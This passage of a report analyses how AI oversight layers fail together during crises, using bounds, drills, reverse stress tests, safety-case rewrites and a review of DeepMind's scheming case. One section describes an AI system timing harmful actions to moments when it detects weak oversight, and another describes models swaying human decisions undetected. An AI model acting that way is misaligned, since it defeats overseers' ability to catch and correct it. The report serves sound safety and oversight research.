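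Using a different model for one of the agents significantly reduced the overlap, but using one from a different company made no further significant difference. The experiment did not involve a monitor checking a system, and part of the overlap could come from the handover. Even so, an analyst who wants to count two copies of one model as separate layers should have direct evidence that they fail on different cases.

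For other systems, the worst-case figure is nearly useless. If four stages must all succeed and each does so 75% of the time, the whole system's lowest possible success rate is zero. Further tests of the separate stages would not raise that figure if they only confirmed the 75% rates. When layers back each other up, the worst-case figure depends only on the best layer, so an organisation that relied on this figure alone would have no reason to add a second safeguard.

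Measuring joint outcomes is the best remedy. Bhardwaj and colleagues used linear programming to find the lowest success rate compatible with their test results for a four-stage system. Adding four measurements of how the stages behave together raised that minimum from 24.6% to 41.2%. They warn against fitting a one-factor model instead and treating its confidence interval as a guarantee. If the model is wrong, more data narrow the interval around the wrong value.

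The right response also depends on the consequences of being wrong. If a safeguard is cheap and the harm it would prevent is irreversible, an organisation may as well plan for the worst case. If that would mean shutting down a service that people need, the organisation should first try to narrow the range.

### AI systems that could choose their moment

All the bounds so far treat the timing of errors as outside the AI system's control. A system that could choose when to misbehave would itself determine how often oversight failures coincide with high stakes. To do this, it would need a goal that harmful actions serve, a way to tell when oversight is weak, and the freedom to wait.

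Suppose the average harm at stake stays at 1.99 units, but such a system acts harmfully only when oversight would miss it. Expected harm is then 1.99, about 18 times the product of the averages and nearly twice the earlier worst case of 1.04. That worst case assumed that the gaps in oversight fell during crises, but not that a system would time its harm to fall in the gaps. Srivastava notes a similar problem with deliberate misuse by people or agents, where the chance of an attempt depends on the controls, so test results hold only for the level of effort and the version tested.

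This is a strong argument for using the upper bound when a system might behave strategically. Opponents argue that current evidence does not justify assuming this of every AI system. Some of the models in section 4 behaved differently when they recognised a test. This is evidence that they can tell when someone may be watching, but it does not establish that they were waiting for a chance to do harm.

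The opposing view is right about many simple systems. A model that scores loan applications one at a time, with no memory and no information about its monitors, cannot time its errors to coincide with high stakes. Its errors may still cluster in a recession, but tests can measure that clustering. The upper bound is a more sensible starting point for an agent that works for days, can read monitoring logs and has wide permissions.

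For systems in between, an analyst can assign a probability to strategic behaviour. If that probability is 10%, and expected harm is 1.99 with strategic behaviour and 0.55 without it, the combined figure is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 1.99, or about 0.69. The 10% is a judgement, so the analyst should also report the two separate figures. Hiding the monitoring schedule and checking a random sample of actions may also help, because a system can't wait for weak oversight if it can't tell when oversight is weak.

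### Choosing scenarios for a stress test

A bound describes what is possible given the data, while a stress test examines what would happen in a severe but plausible scenario and needs no estimate of how likely that scenario is. Srivastava proposes at least one such scenario for every severe or irreversible kind of harm, and treats an organisation's ability to withstand it as unresolved until someone has assessed it.

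The scenario should begin with an event and follow its effects on the stakes and the oversight. Suppose an AI system dispatches ambulances and a river floods the city. Emergency calls triple, and each delay does more harm. The map data are now out of date, which causes more errors and misleads the reviewers who check them. Half the reviewers can't get to work, and the monitor times out because the network is overloaded. Each effect changes a number in the joint model, and an analyst who stressed one layer at a time could easily overlook several of them.

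Shocking the stakes and the miss rate together matters for the same reason that the Basel Committee wants banks to shock trades and collateral together. In normal conditions, the two-state example has 1 unit of harm at stake and a miss rate of 5%, so the harm that gets through is 0.05. Raising only the stakes to 100 gives 5, and raising only the miss rate to 50% gives 0.5. Raising both gives 50, whereas adding the separate increases to the original 0.05 would give about 5.5.

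Good sources of scenarios include the organisation's own near misses, disasters at similar organisations and the list of shared dependencies in section 5. At least one scenario should disable two layers at once. Srivastava treats two controls as possibly correlated unless a test with both degraded shows otherwise.

### Unannounced drills with planted errors

A stress test on paper still needs a miss rate for the scenario, which a drill with planted errors, like the exercise in section 3, can provide. Srivastava would credit human oversight only after such a test at a realistic workload, and would also measure how quickly reviewers escalate problems. A reviewer who has no power to block or reverse an action does not provide oversight, whatever the detection rate.

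Running the same drill with and without a control shows how much the control contributes. In Srivastava's invented example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 does with it, so the control seems to remove 96% of the harm. A safer estimate is 59%, which comes from comparing the upper confidence limit on the harm rate with the control to the lower limit on the rate without it.

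*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, offers a way to measure how much knowing about a drill affects reviewers. The testers establish the right answer independently, introduce one known error and compare responses to a neutral request and to an explicit request to audit the work. An oversight drill could similarly give some reviewers their cases as usual and tell others that the queue contains planted errors.

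Suppose the reviewers who know about the test miss 8 of 40 errors (20%) and those who don't know miss 20 of 40 (50%). The difference of 30 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 50 points. An organisation that ran only announced drills would use 20% in its safety case and understate the risk by more than half.

To make an unannounced drill safe, a small team should keep a list of the planted cases, stop them from having any real effect and end the drill at once if a real emergency begins. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers will soon notice something unusual if testers plant 40 in 200 cases. Spreading the 40 errors over 2,000 cases lowers the rate to 2%, though the drill takes longer.

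A drill is still somewhat artificial even if nobody suspects it, since planted errors may differ from real ones and testers can't recreate the fear of a disaster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the same limitation in a proposed test of how often an organisation would catch an AI system instructed to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses in code or manipulate evaluations. It says that oversight that does better in the test will probably do better in real work, other things being equal, but that a controlled experiment doesn't quite measure the oversight achieved in practice. It also rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate, because the test needs an isolated copy of the real working environment.

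A drill therefore gives stronger evidence when oversight does badly than when it does well, because reviewers who catch every planted error may have had an easy drill. Reviewers who miss half of the errors under mild artificial stress are unlikely to do much better in a real disaster, unless the planted errors were unusually subtle or real danger makes reviewers far more careful.

### A reverse stress test

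A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works backward to the conditions that would cause it. This is useful when nobody can agree on a crisis miss rate, because people can often agree on how much harm is acceptable.

Suppose expected harm in the two-state example must stay below 0.2. The normal state contributes 0.99 × 1 × 5%, or about 0.05, which leaves 0.15 for the crisis state. The crisis state contributes 0.01 × 100 × its miss rate, so that miss rate must stay below about 15%.

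The analyst can then turn this limit into conditions that staff can recognise. The table shows one condition at a time, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Condition | Where the limit breaks |
|---|---|
| Share of crisis actions a monitor checks, if it misses 10% of the errors it checks | Below 94% |
| Cases per hour for the reviewer in section 3, if late cases go ahead unchecked | Above about 7.7 |
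| Share of time in crisis, if the crisis miss rate is 10% | Above 1.5% |
| Harm at stake in a crisis, if the crisis miss rate is 10% | Above 150 units |

The reviewer can clear ten cases an hour and misses 5% of the errors in cases reviewed on time. At 7.7 arrivals an hour, about 10% of cases are late, which brings the overall miss rate to 15%. A reviewer who is idle almost a quarter of the time may therefore already be too busy for this target, which few managers would guess from an average miss rate of 5.45%.

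The limit also determines how much testing is necessary. To show with 95% confidence that the crisis miss rate is below 15%, the organisation needs 19 independent planted errors if reviewers catch them all, 30 if they miss one and 40 if they miss two. It should fix the numbers of errors and permitted misses before the drill, because otherwise it could keep adding errors until it happened to pass.

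If the organisation can't show that the miss rate is low enough, it can limit the harm instead. Kenyon and Green found that buying options to cap a bank's exposure typically halved the practical worst-case cost of wrong-way risk. For an AI system, the cap might be a maximum payment, a smaller number of automatic actions per hour or a ban on irreversible actions during an emergency. With a crisis miss rate of 50%, the example meets its target if the harm at stake in a crisis is at most 30 units. If a cap limits that harm to 15 units and doesn't depend on the oversight layers, the example meets its target even when oversight misses every error in the crisis.

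## Writing the dependence into a safety case

Bounds, drills and caps can persuade an outsider only if the organisation explains how they support its conclusion. In a safety case, the organisation breaks that conclusion into claims, gives evidence for each, and answers the defeaters, the specific reasons a claim might be false. Published safety cases for AI systems offer few useful examples of how to do this for oversight in a crisis, and the outside review mentioned in section 7 shows what is missing.

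### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer does not share. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly in tests of both. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* concludes that a model that fails these tests "very likely isn't capable of successfully scheming in deployment".

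*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a three-month review by six people from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, who each spent about a day a week on it. They first read the safety case separately to avoid groupthink, then searched it for defeaters and wrote three counter-cases. The aim of a counter-case is to show that the evidence falls short of the conclusion, not to prove that the system is dangerous.

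One counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind's argument is about what the model can't do, but how much stealth a model needs depends on who is watching it. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, and that AI systems would face comparable oversight. If this is wrong, even a clumsy model might do severe harm.

The reviewers gave several reasons to doubt the assumption. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the update got past the company's controls without any stealth. AI systems may also be harder to oversee than employees. Copies of a model share weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so many copies may fail in the same way at once. They may produce more work than people can review, and the people checking it are subject to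 time pressure, alert fatigue and automation bias. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. If AI systems also help to write the monitors and logs, oversight partly depends on the systems being overseen.

The counter-case identifies plausible mechanisms but doesn't measure how much they weaken oversight, and a few disasters don't show how often ordinary oversight fails. It is still enough to defeat the assumption because, as section 7 mentioned, DeepMind didn't say what that oversight would consist of. It also implies that if overloaded overseers miss clumsy sabotage in a crisis, a model needs less stealth just when the stakes are highest. The reviewers did not spell this out, and testing the model alone cannot reveal it.

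The reviewers also found dependence in the test evidence. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests, so the 11 results are much weaker evidence for the conclusion than 11 independent results would be.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Three months after the review, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described the DeepMind safety team's progress in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* without mentioning the review. The team still uses the stealth and awareness tests in its risk assessments and is working to improve the quality and coverage of its monitors. In DeepMind's defence, it had itself listed several of the weaknesses in human oversight. The reviewers also couldn't tell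 whether the safety case had informed a release decision or was only research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release.

### What other developers and governments publish

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), engineers who partly automated tasks such as clinical diagnosis and driving often treated human oversight as a central safeguard. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, describes work that identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm and found that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if they are not monitored. A developer that depends on monitoring in this way needs to know how it performs during an emergency.

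Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes using automated systems and human reviews to watch for misuse of its consumer products. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that DeepMind has built a prototype monitor for coding agents, which has analysed about a million tasks and passes suspicious findings to people. Most flagged events came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to fulfil it. Neither source gives a stressed miss rate for any of these layers, or the share of errors that get past both the monitor and the people.

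The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes independence in its description of defence in depth (section 1). Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) come much closer to asking for the right evidence in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government. They recommend slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch under a real workload. For past cases, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, they recommend that people with enough time and resources establish it first. They also warn that an AI judge may make the same errors as the system it evaluates. Their analysis does not commit the government to any of this.

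Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss-of-control risk in a separate section. A developer that assumes its oversight layers fail independently should state that assumption in such a section, where a reviewer will look for it.

### Rewriting a weak claim

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers and justifies this in its safety case with one sentence: "Three independent layers each catch 90% of wrong payments, so only one in 1,000 gets through." The layers are an automated monitor, a human reviewer, and an evening check that recalls wrong payments before the bank settles them. The figures are invented.

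An analyst should first find out which payments each layer examines. If the reviewer sees only payments that the monitor has flagged, as with DeepMind's coding monitor, the reviewer can't catch anything the monitor misses. Even if each layer catches 90% of the wrong payments it sees and the layers' errors are unrelated, the monitor and reviewer together catch only 90% of 90%, or 81%. With the evening check, 1.9% of wrong payments still get through, which is 19 times the claimed share.

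The analyst should then consider a crisis, such as criminals breaking into suppliers' email accounts and sending the company a flood of forged invoices. Without oversight, wrong payments would cost an average of $2,000 on an ordinary day and $200,000 on a crisis day. With four crisis days a year, that comes to 361 × $2,000 + 4 × $200,000, or about $1.5 million a year. If one wrong payment in 1,000 got past oversight, the company would expect to lose about $1,500 a year.

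The company's tests suggest a much larger loss. In drills at a crisis workload, the evening check missed 7 of 30 planted payments, so its miss rate could be as high as 40% (the one-sided 95% limit). The monitor and reviewer did worse. Since the company doesn't know whether they miss the same payments as the evening check, it has to allow for a joint miss rate of 40% in a crisis. In ordinary conditions, 20 of 1,000 planted payments got past all three layers, so the joint miss rate could be as high as about 3%. Expected losses could therefore reach 3% of $722,000 plus 40% of $800,000, or about $342,000 a year, which is more than 200 times the figure implied by the original sentence.

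Better wording can't fix this, so the company has to change the system. It arranges for its bank to cap the agent's payments at $20,000 a day during a crisis. The four crisis days then contribute at most 4 × $20,000 × 40%, or $32,000, and the total falls to about $54,000. The company can now make a claim that it can defend:

> For the next six months, with the model, tools and payment limits listed here, expected losses from wrong payments will stay below $60,000 a year. On any day the company has declared a crisis, the agent can lose at most $20,000, even if every oversight layer fails. The estimate for crises does not assume that the layers fail independently.

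The first sentence limits expected harm and the second limits the worst case. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers of its case had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Stating the limit in dollars avoids that problem. The company then needs a claim for each layer in each state, and one about how the layers' failures combine.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
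|---|---|---|
| There are four crisis days a year, and the company recognises each at once from a bank's fraud alert or a queue of more than 50 payments | Ten years of payment and fraud records | A new kind of fraud triggers neither sign |
| The harm at stake averages $2,000 on an ordinary day and is at most $20,000 in a crisis | Payment records and a test of the bank's cap | The agent can pay from a second account |
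| In ordinary conditions, each layer misses about 10% of the wrong payments it sees, and at most 3% get past all three | 1,000 planted payments | A new model version makes different errors |
| In a crisis, the monitor misses 28% of wrong payments and the reviewer misses half of those it flags, so 64% get past both | Unannounced drills at a crisis workload | Real forgeries are harder to spot than planted ones |
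| In a crisis, the evening check misses at most 40% | 7 misses in 30 planted payments, spread over several drills | Other companies overload the bank's recall desk on the same day |
| Dependence: in a crisis, up to 40% of wrong payments get past all three layers | The joint miss rate can't exceed that of the best layer | Criminals learn to send payments that settle before the check runs |

The company has to answer each defeater or show that the main claim survives it. Slow recognition of a crisis is particularly important because one crisis day in ten years without the cap would add $72,000 ($180,000 × 40%) to expected losses over the decade. That is $7,200 a year, enough to raise the total to about $61,000 and make the main claim false. A permanent cap of $100,000 a day, which applies whether or not anyone has noticed a crisis, would reduce the addition to $3,200 a year and keep the total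 at about $57,000.

The 40% comes from the evening check alone, so the company gets no credit for its monitor and reviewer in a crisis. If the failures were independent, only 26% of wrong payments would get past all three layers. To use that lower figure, the company would have to test the evening check under crisis conditions, on the payments that the monitor and reviewer let through.

Evidence also needs an argument that connects it to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline of a safety case for using test evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough. The payment company would make the same mistake if it attached its drill results without explaining why it thinks planted forgeries resemble real ones. It could explain, for example, that its fraud team copied them from recent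 cases.

Finally, the company should list the events that would end the claim early. DeepMind's case covered the tested model's immediate successors within four months, but the external reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. The payment company could reopen its case if it changes the model or the monitor, loses a quarter of its reviewers, or sees more than seven misses in the next 30 drill payments.

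### Reducing the dependence and what it costs

The cap made the payment agent's safety case defensible, but it will delay payments to genuine suppliers during a crisis. A cap that covered only new or recently changed bank accounts would delay fewer genuine payments, but it would not stop wrong payments to older accounts. Other ways of reducing wrong-way risk also have drawbacks, and some can create new dependence.

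When people have to review an AI system's actions, an organisation can cap how many the system submits, based on how many they could review in a crisis. Suppose ten reviewers each clear ten cases an hour, but in a crisis only five can get to work and each clears six. Capacity falls from 100 cases an hour to 30. If the organisation leaves a fifth of that spare to keep queues short, the system can submit 24 cases an hour. Keeping this cap permanently would waste about three-quarters of the reviewers' normal capacity. Applying it only in a crisis wastes much less, but protection then depends on recognising the crisis promptly.

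The organisation can also slow the AI system whenever the reviewers fall behind, without anyone having to declare a crisis. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must add delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The reviewer in section 3 could clear ten cases an hour but received 15, so the backlog reached 20 after four hours. If seven of those 15 cases came from low-priority agents, and the organisation paused these agents once the backlog reached five, it would start shrinking after the first hour. Pausing the agents delays their work, and managers have to agree in advance on which work can wait.

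A short queue doesn't prove that reviewers are coping, since they may be rushing (section 3). Reid and colleagues therefore advise tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they escalate or override, and how many planted errors they catch. An organisation that paused its agents only when the queue grew would miss the hurried reviewing that does the most damage.

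A pause also has to reach every agent. If a supervising agent has started other agents and someone shuts it down, the others may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown on to them automatically and giving every agent a time limit in case this fails. Even then, an organisation can't pause agents that belong to its suppliers or customers. It can only stop acting on those agents' requests.

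Adding a layer of a different kind, such as simple rules alongside an AI judge, can catch errors that similar layers all miss (section 4), but it also produces false alarms. If new rules wrongly flag 2% of 5,000 correct actions a day, reviewers have 100 more cases to check, or about ten hours of work. In a crisis, that extra load could make them miss more of the real errors. An organisation should test the whole stack with the new layer, at the expected workload, before claiming credit for the layer.

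Giving reviewers AI assistance is a cheaper way to increase their capacity. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search and summarise agents' logs. Shah and Farquhar report that evidence found by an AI helped people a lot in checking facts, but that also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which reduced their accuracy.

Reserving reviewers for emergencies avoids that problem but means paying people who are rarely needed. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving a share of decisions to people, partly to maintain their skills. Reserve staff could make those decisions on ordinary days and switch to reviewing in a crisis, if their usual work can wait. Alternatively, automated rules could handle small, reversible actions so that people can concentrate on the rest, but this works only if the rules correctly classify which actions are small.

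If some actions still go unchecked after all of this, the system can fail closed and block them. The organisation then loses the value of those actions, and staff may respond by switching the check off, as section 6 described. The safety case should name the people who can release a blocked action and those who can stop or reverse an action. Reid and colleagues include that authority among their controls.

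### A fixed safety multiplier

A regulator could avoid much of this analysis by making every developer multiply its estimated harm by a fixed factor, as the Basel Committee does with alpha. A reviewer could check the result in seconds, and a developer couldn't lower it by choosing a convenient correlation. The rule would also be a reminder that the simple estimate is usually too low.

However, nobody has the data to set the factor. Alpha's default value of 1.4 would raise the payment company's original estimate from $1,500 to about $2,100, but losses could reach $342,000. The correct factor was 19 for the three-layer example in section 7, 43 for a two-layer example in section 1, and 0.6 when oversight improved in a crisis. A factor large enough for the worst of these cases would penalise an organisation whose reviewers do well in emergencies.

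A developer can also game a fixed factor by adding layers. Three layers that each miss 10% have a joint miss rate of 0.1% if they fail independently, and a factor of 20 raises that to 2%. Adding a fourth layer with the same miss rate lowers the claimed rate to 0.2%, even if the fourth layer is a copy of the third. A minimum would be harder to game. For example, a regulator could reject any claimed joint miss rate below one-tenth of the best layer's own rate. The developer could then claim no less than 1%, however many copies it added. The choice of one-tenth is arbitrary until there are data to support it.

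A regulator could collect those data by adapting the banking rules. As section 2 described, a bank can replace the default alpha with its own estimate, subject to a minimum. The regulator could similarly let developers replace a cautious default with the results of their own crisis drills, subject to a minimum. Developers would then have a reason to run drills, and if they had to report the results in a common format, the regulator could gradually improve the default. These reports would be useful because, as Reid and colleagues note, data on agent failures are scarce and public databases mostly record incidents that have already become public.

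Feakins and colleagues would probably be wary of any fixed number. They object to turning the arguments in safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case should adapt to the system and change over its lifetime. A default that developers can replace with evidence partly meets this concern, but some developers would no doubt accept the default without investigating their own system.

### Questions for a reviewer

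The external reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend trying to break a safety case, and forming a view of its weakest parts before reading the developer's own assessment. Someone reviewing claims about oversight could begin by writing down how a crisis might affect each layer, then put these questions to the developer:

1. What decision does the case support, and which model version, tools and oversight layers does it cover?
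2. Does each layer check every action, or only those that another layer passes on?
3. Which observable signs define a crisis, and did the developer choose them before seeing the test results?
4. How often is each layer running in a crisis, and what share of errors does it miss when it is?
5. How many errors, on how many separate occasions, support each stressed miss rate? Did the reviewers know about the test?
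6. Where does the developer multiply miss rates, and what evidence shows that the layers fail independently in that state?
7. Does the main claim still hold if the joint miss rate is as high as the best layer's own rate?
8. Who can stop the system, and how long did it take them in the last drill?
9. Could the AI system read, change or help to build any part of its own oversight?
10. What change or test result would make the developer restrict the system or withdraw it?

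A developer may have good security reasons not to publish some of the answers. The reviewers of DeepMind's case suggest that the developer should then state that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. They would also want sample logs, monitor outputs and near misses, because a written description doesn't prove that anyone applied the controls. Their full review took about four person-months for a single round, without much exchange with the developer.

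### Whether the numbers give false confidence

A figure such as $60,000 can make a series of guesses look like a measurement. Feakins and colleagues describe the danger of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also discuss Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases for frontier AI have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Numbers could make both problems worse, because managers may quote the total and forget the conditions attached to it.

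The reviewers of DeepMind's case deliberately gave no probabilities, because they considered the necessary judgements highly subjective and because the pieces of evidence overlapped. Calculation also could not settle the main disagreement, which was over whether the tests resembled real use. Two of the reviewers worked through a formal method for weighing the evidence and found the process valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The doubt about whether tests resemble real use also applies to the payment company's 40%, which allows for chance variation in the drills but not for differences between the drills and a real fraud.

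The objection is decisive for the most severe harms. The reviewers note that safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system from the outside. Drills with thirty planted errors, or even 3,000, cannot demonstrate a failure rate anywhere near that low. If an AI system could do harm on that scale, its developer has to rely on firm limits on what the system can do rather than on a low estimate from drills.

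For lesser harms, a safety case that leaves out the numbers still relies on the implicit multiplication described in section 1, but gives readers nothing to check. If it states that the evening check misses at most 40% of wrong payments in a crisis, readers can challenge that claim, and the next drill might refute it.

A rough number can also be enough for a decision. Without the cap, the payment company would meet its $60,000 target only if fewer than about 5% of wrong payments got past all three layers in a crisis. To show that, it would need to plant about 60 independent wrong payments and have at least one layer catch each of them. Until it has such evidence, it should keep the cap, whether the true rate is 10% or 60%.
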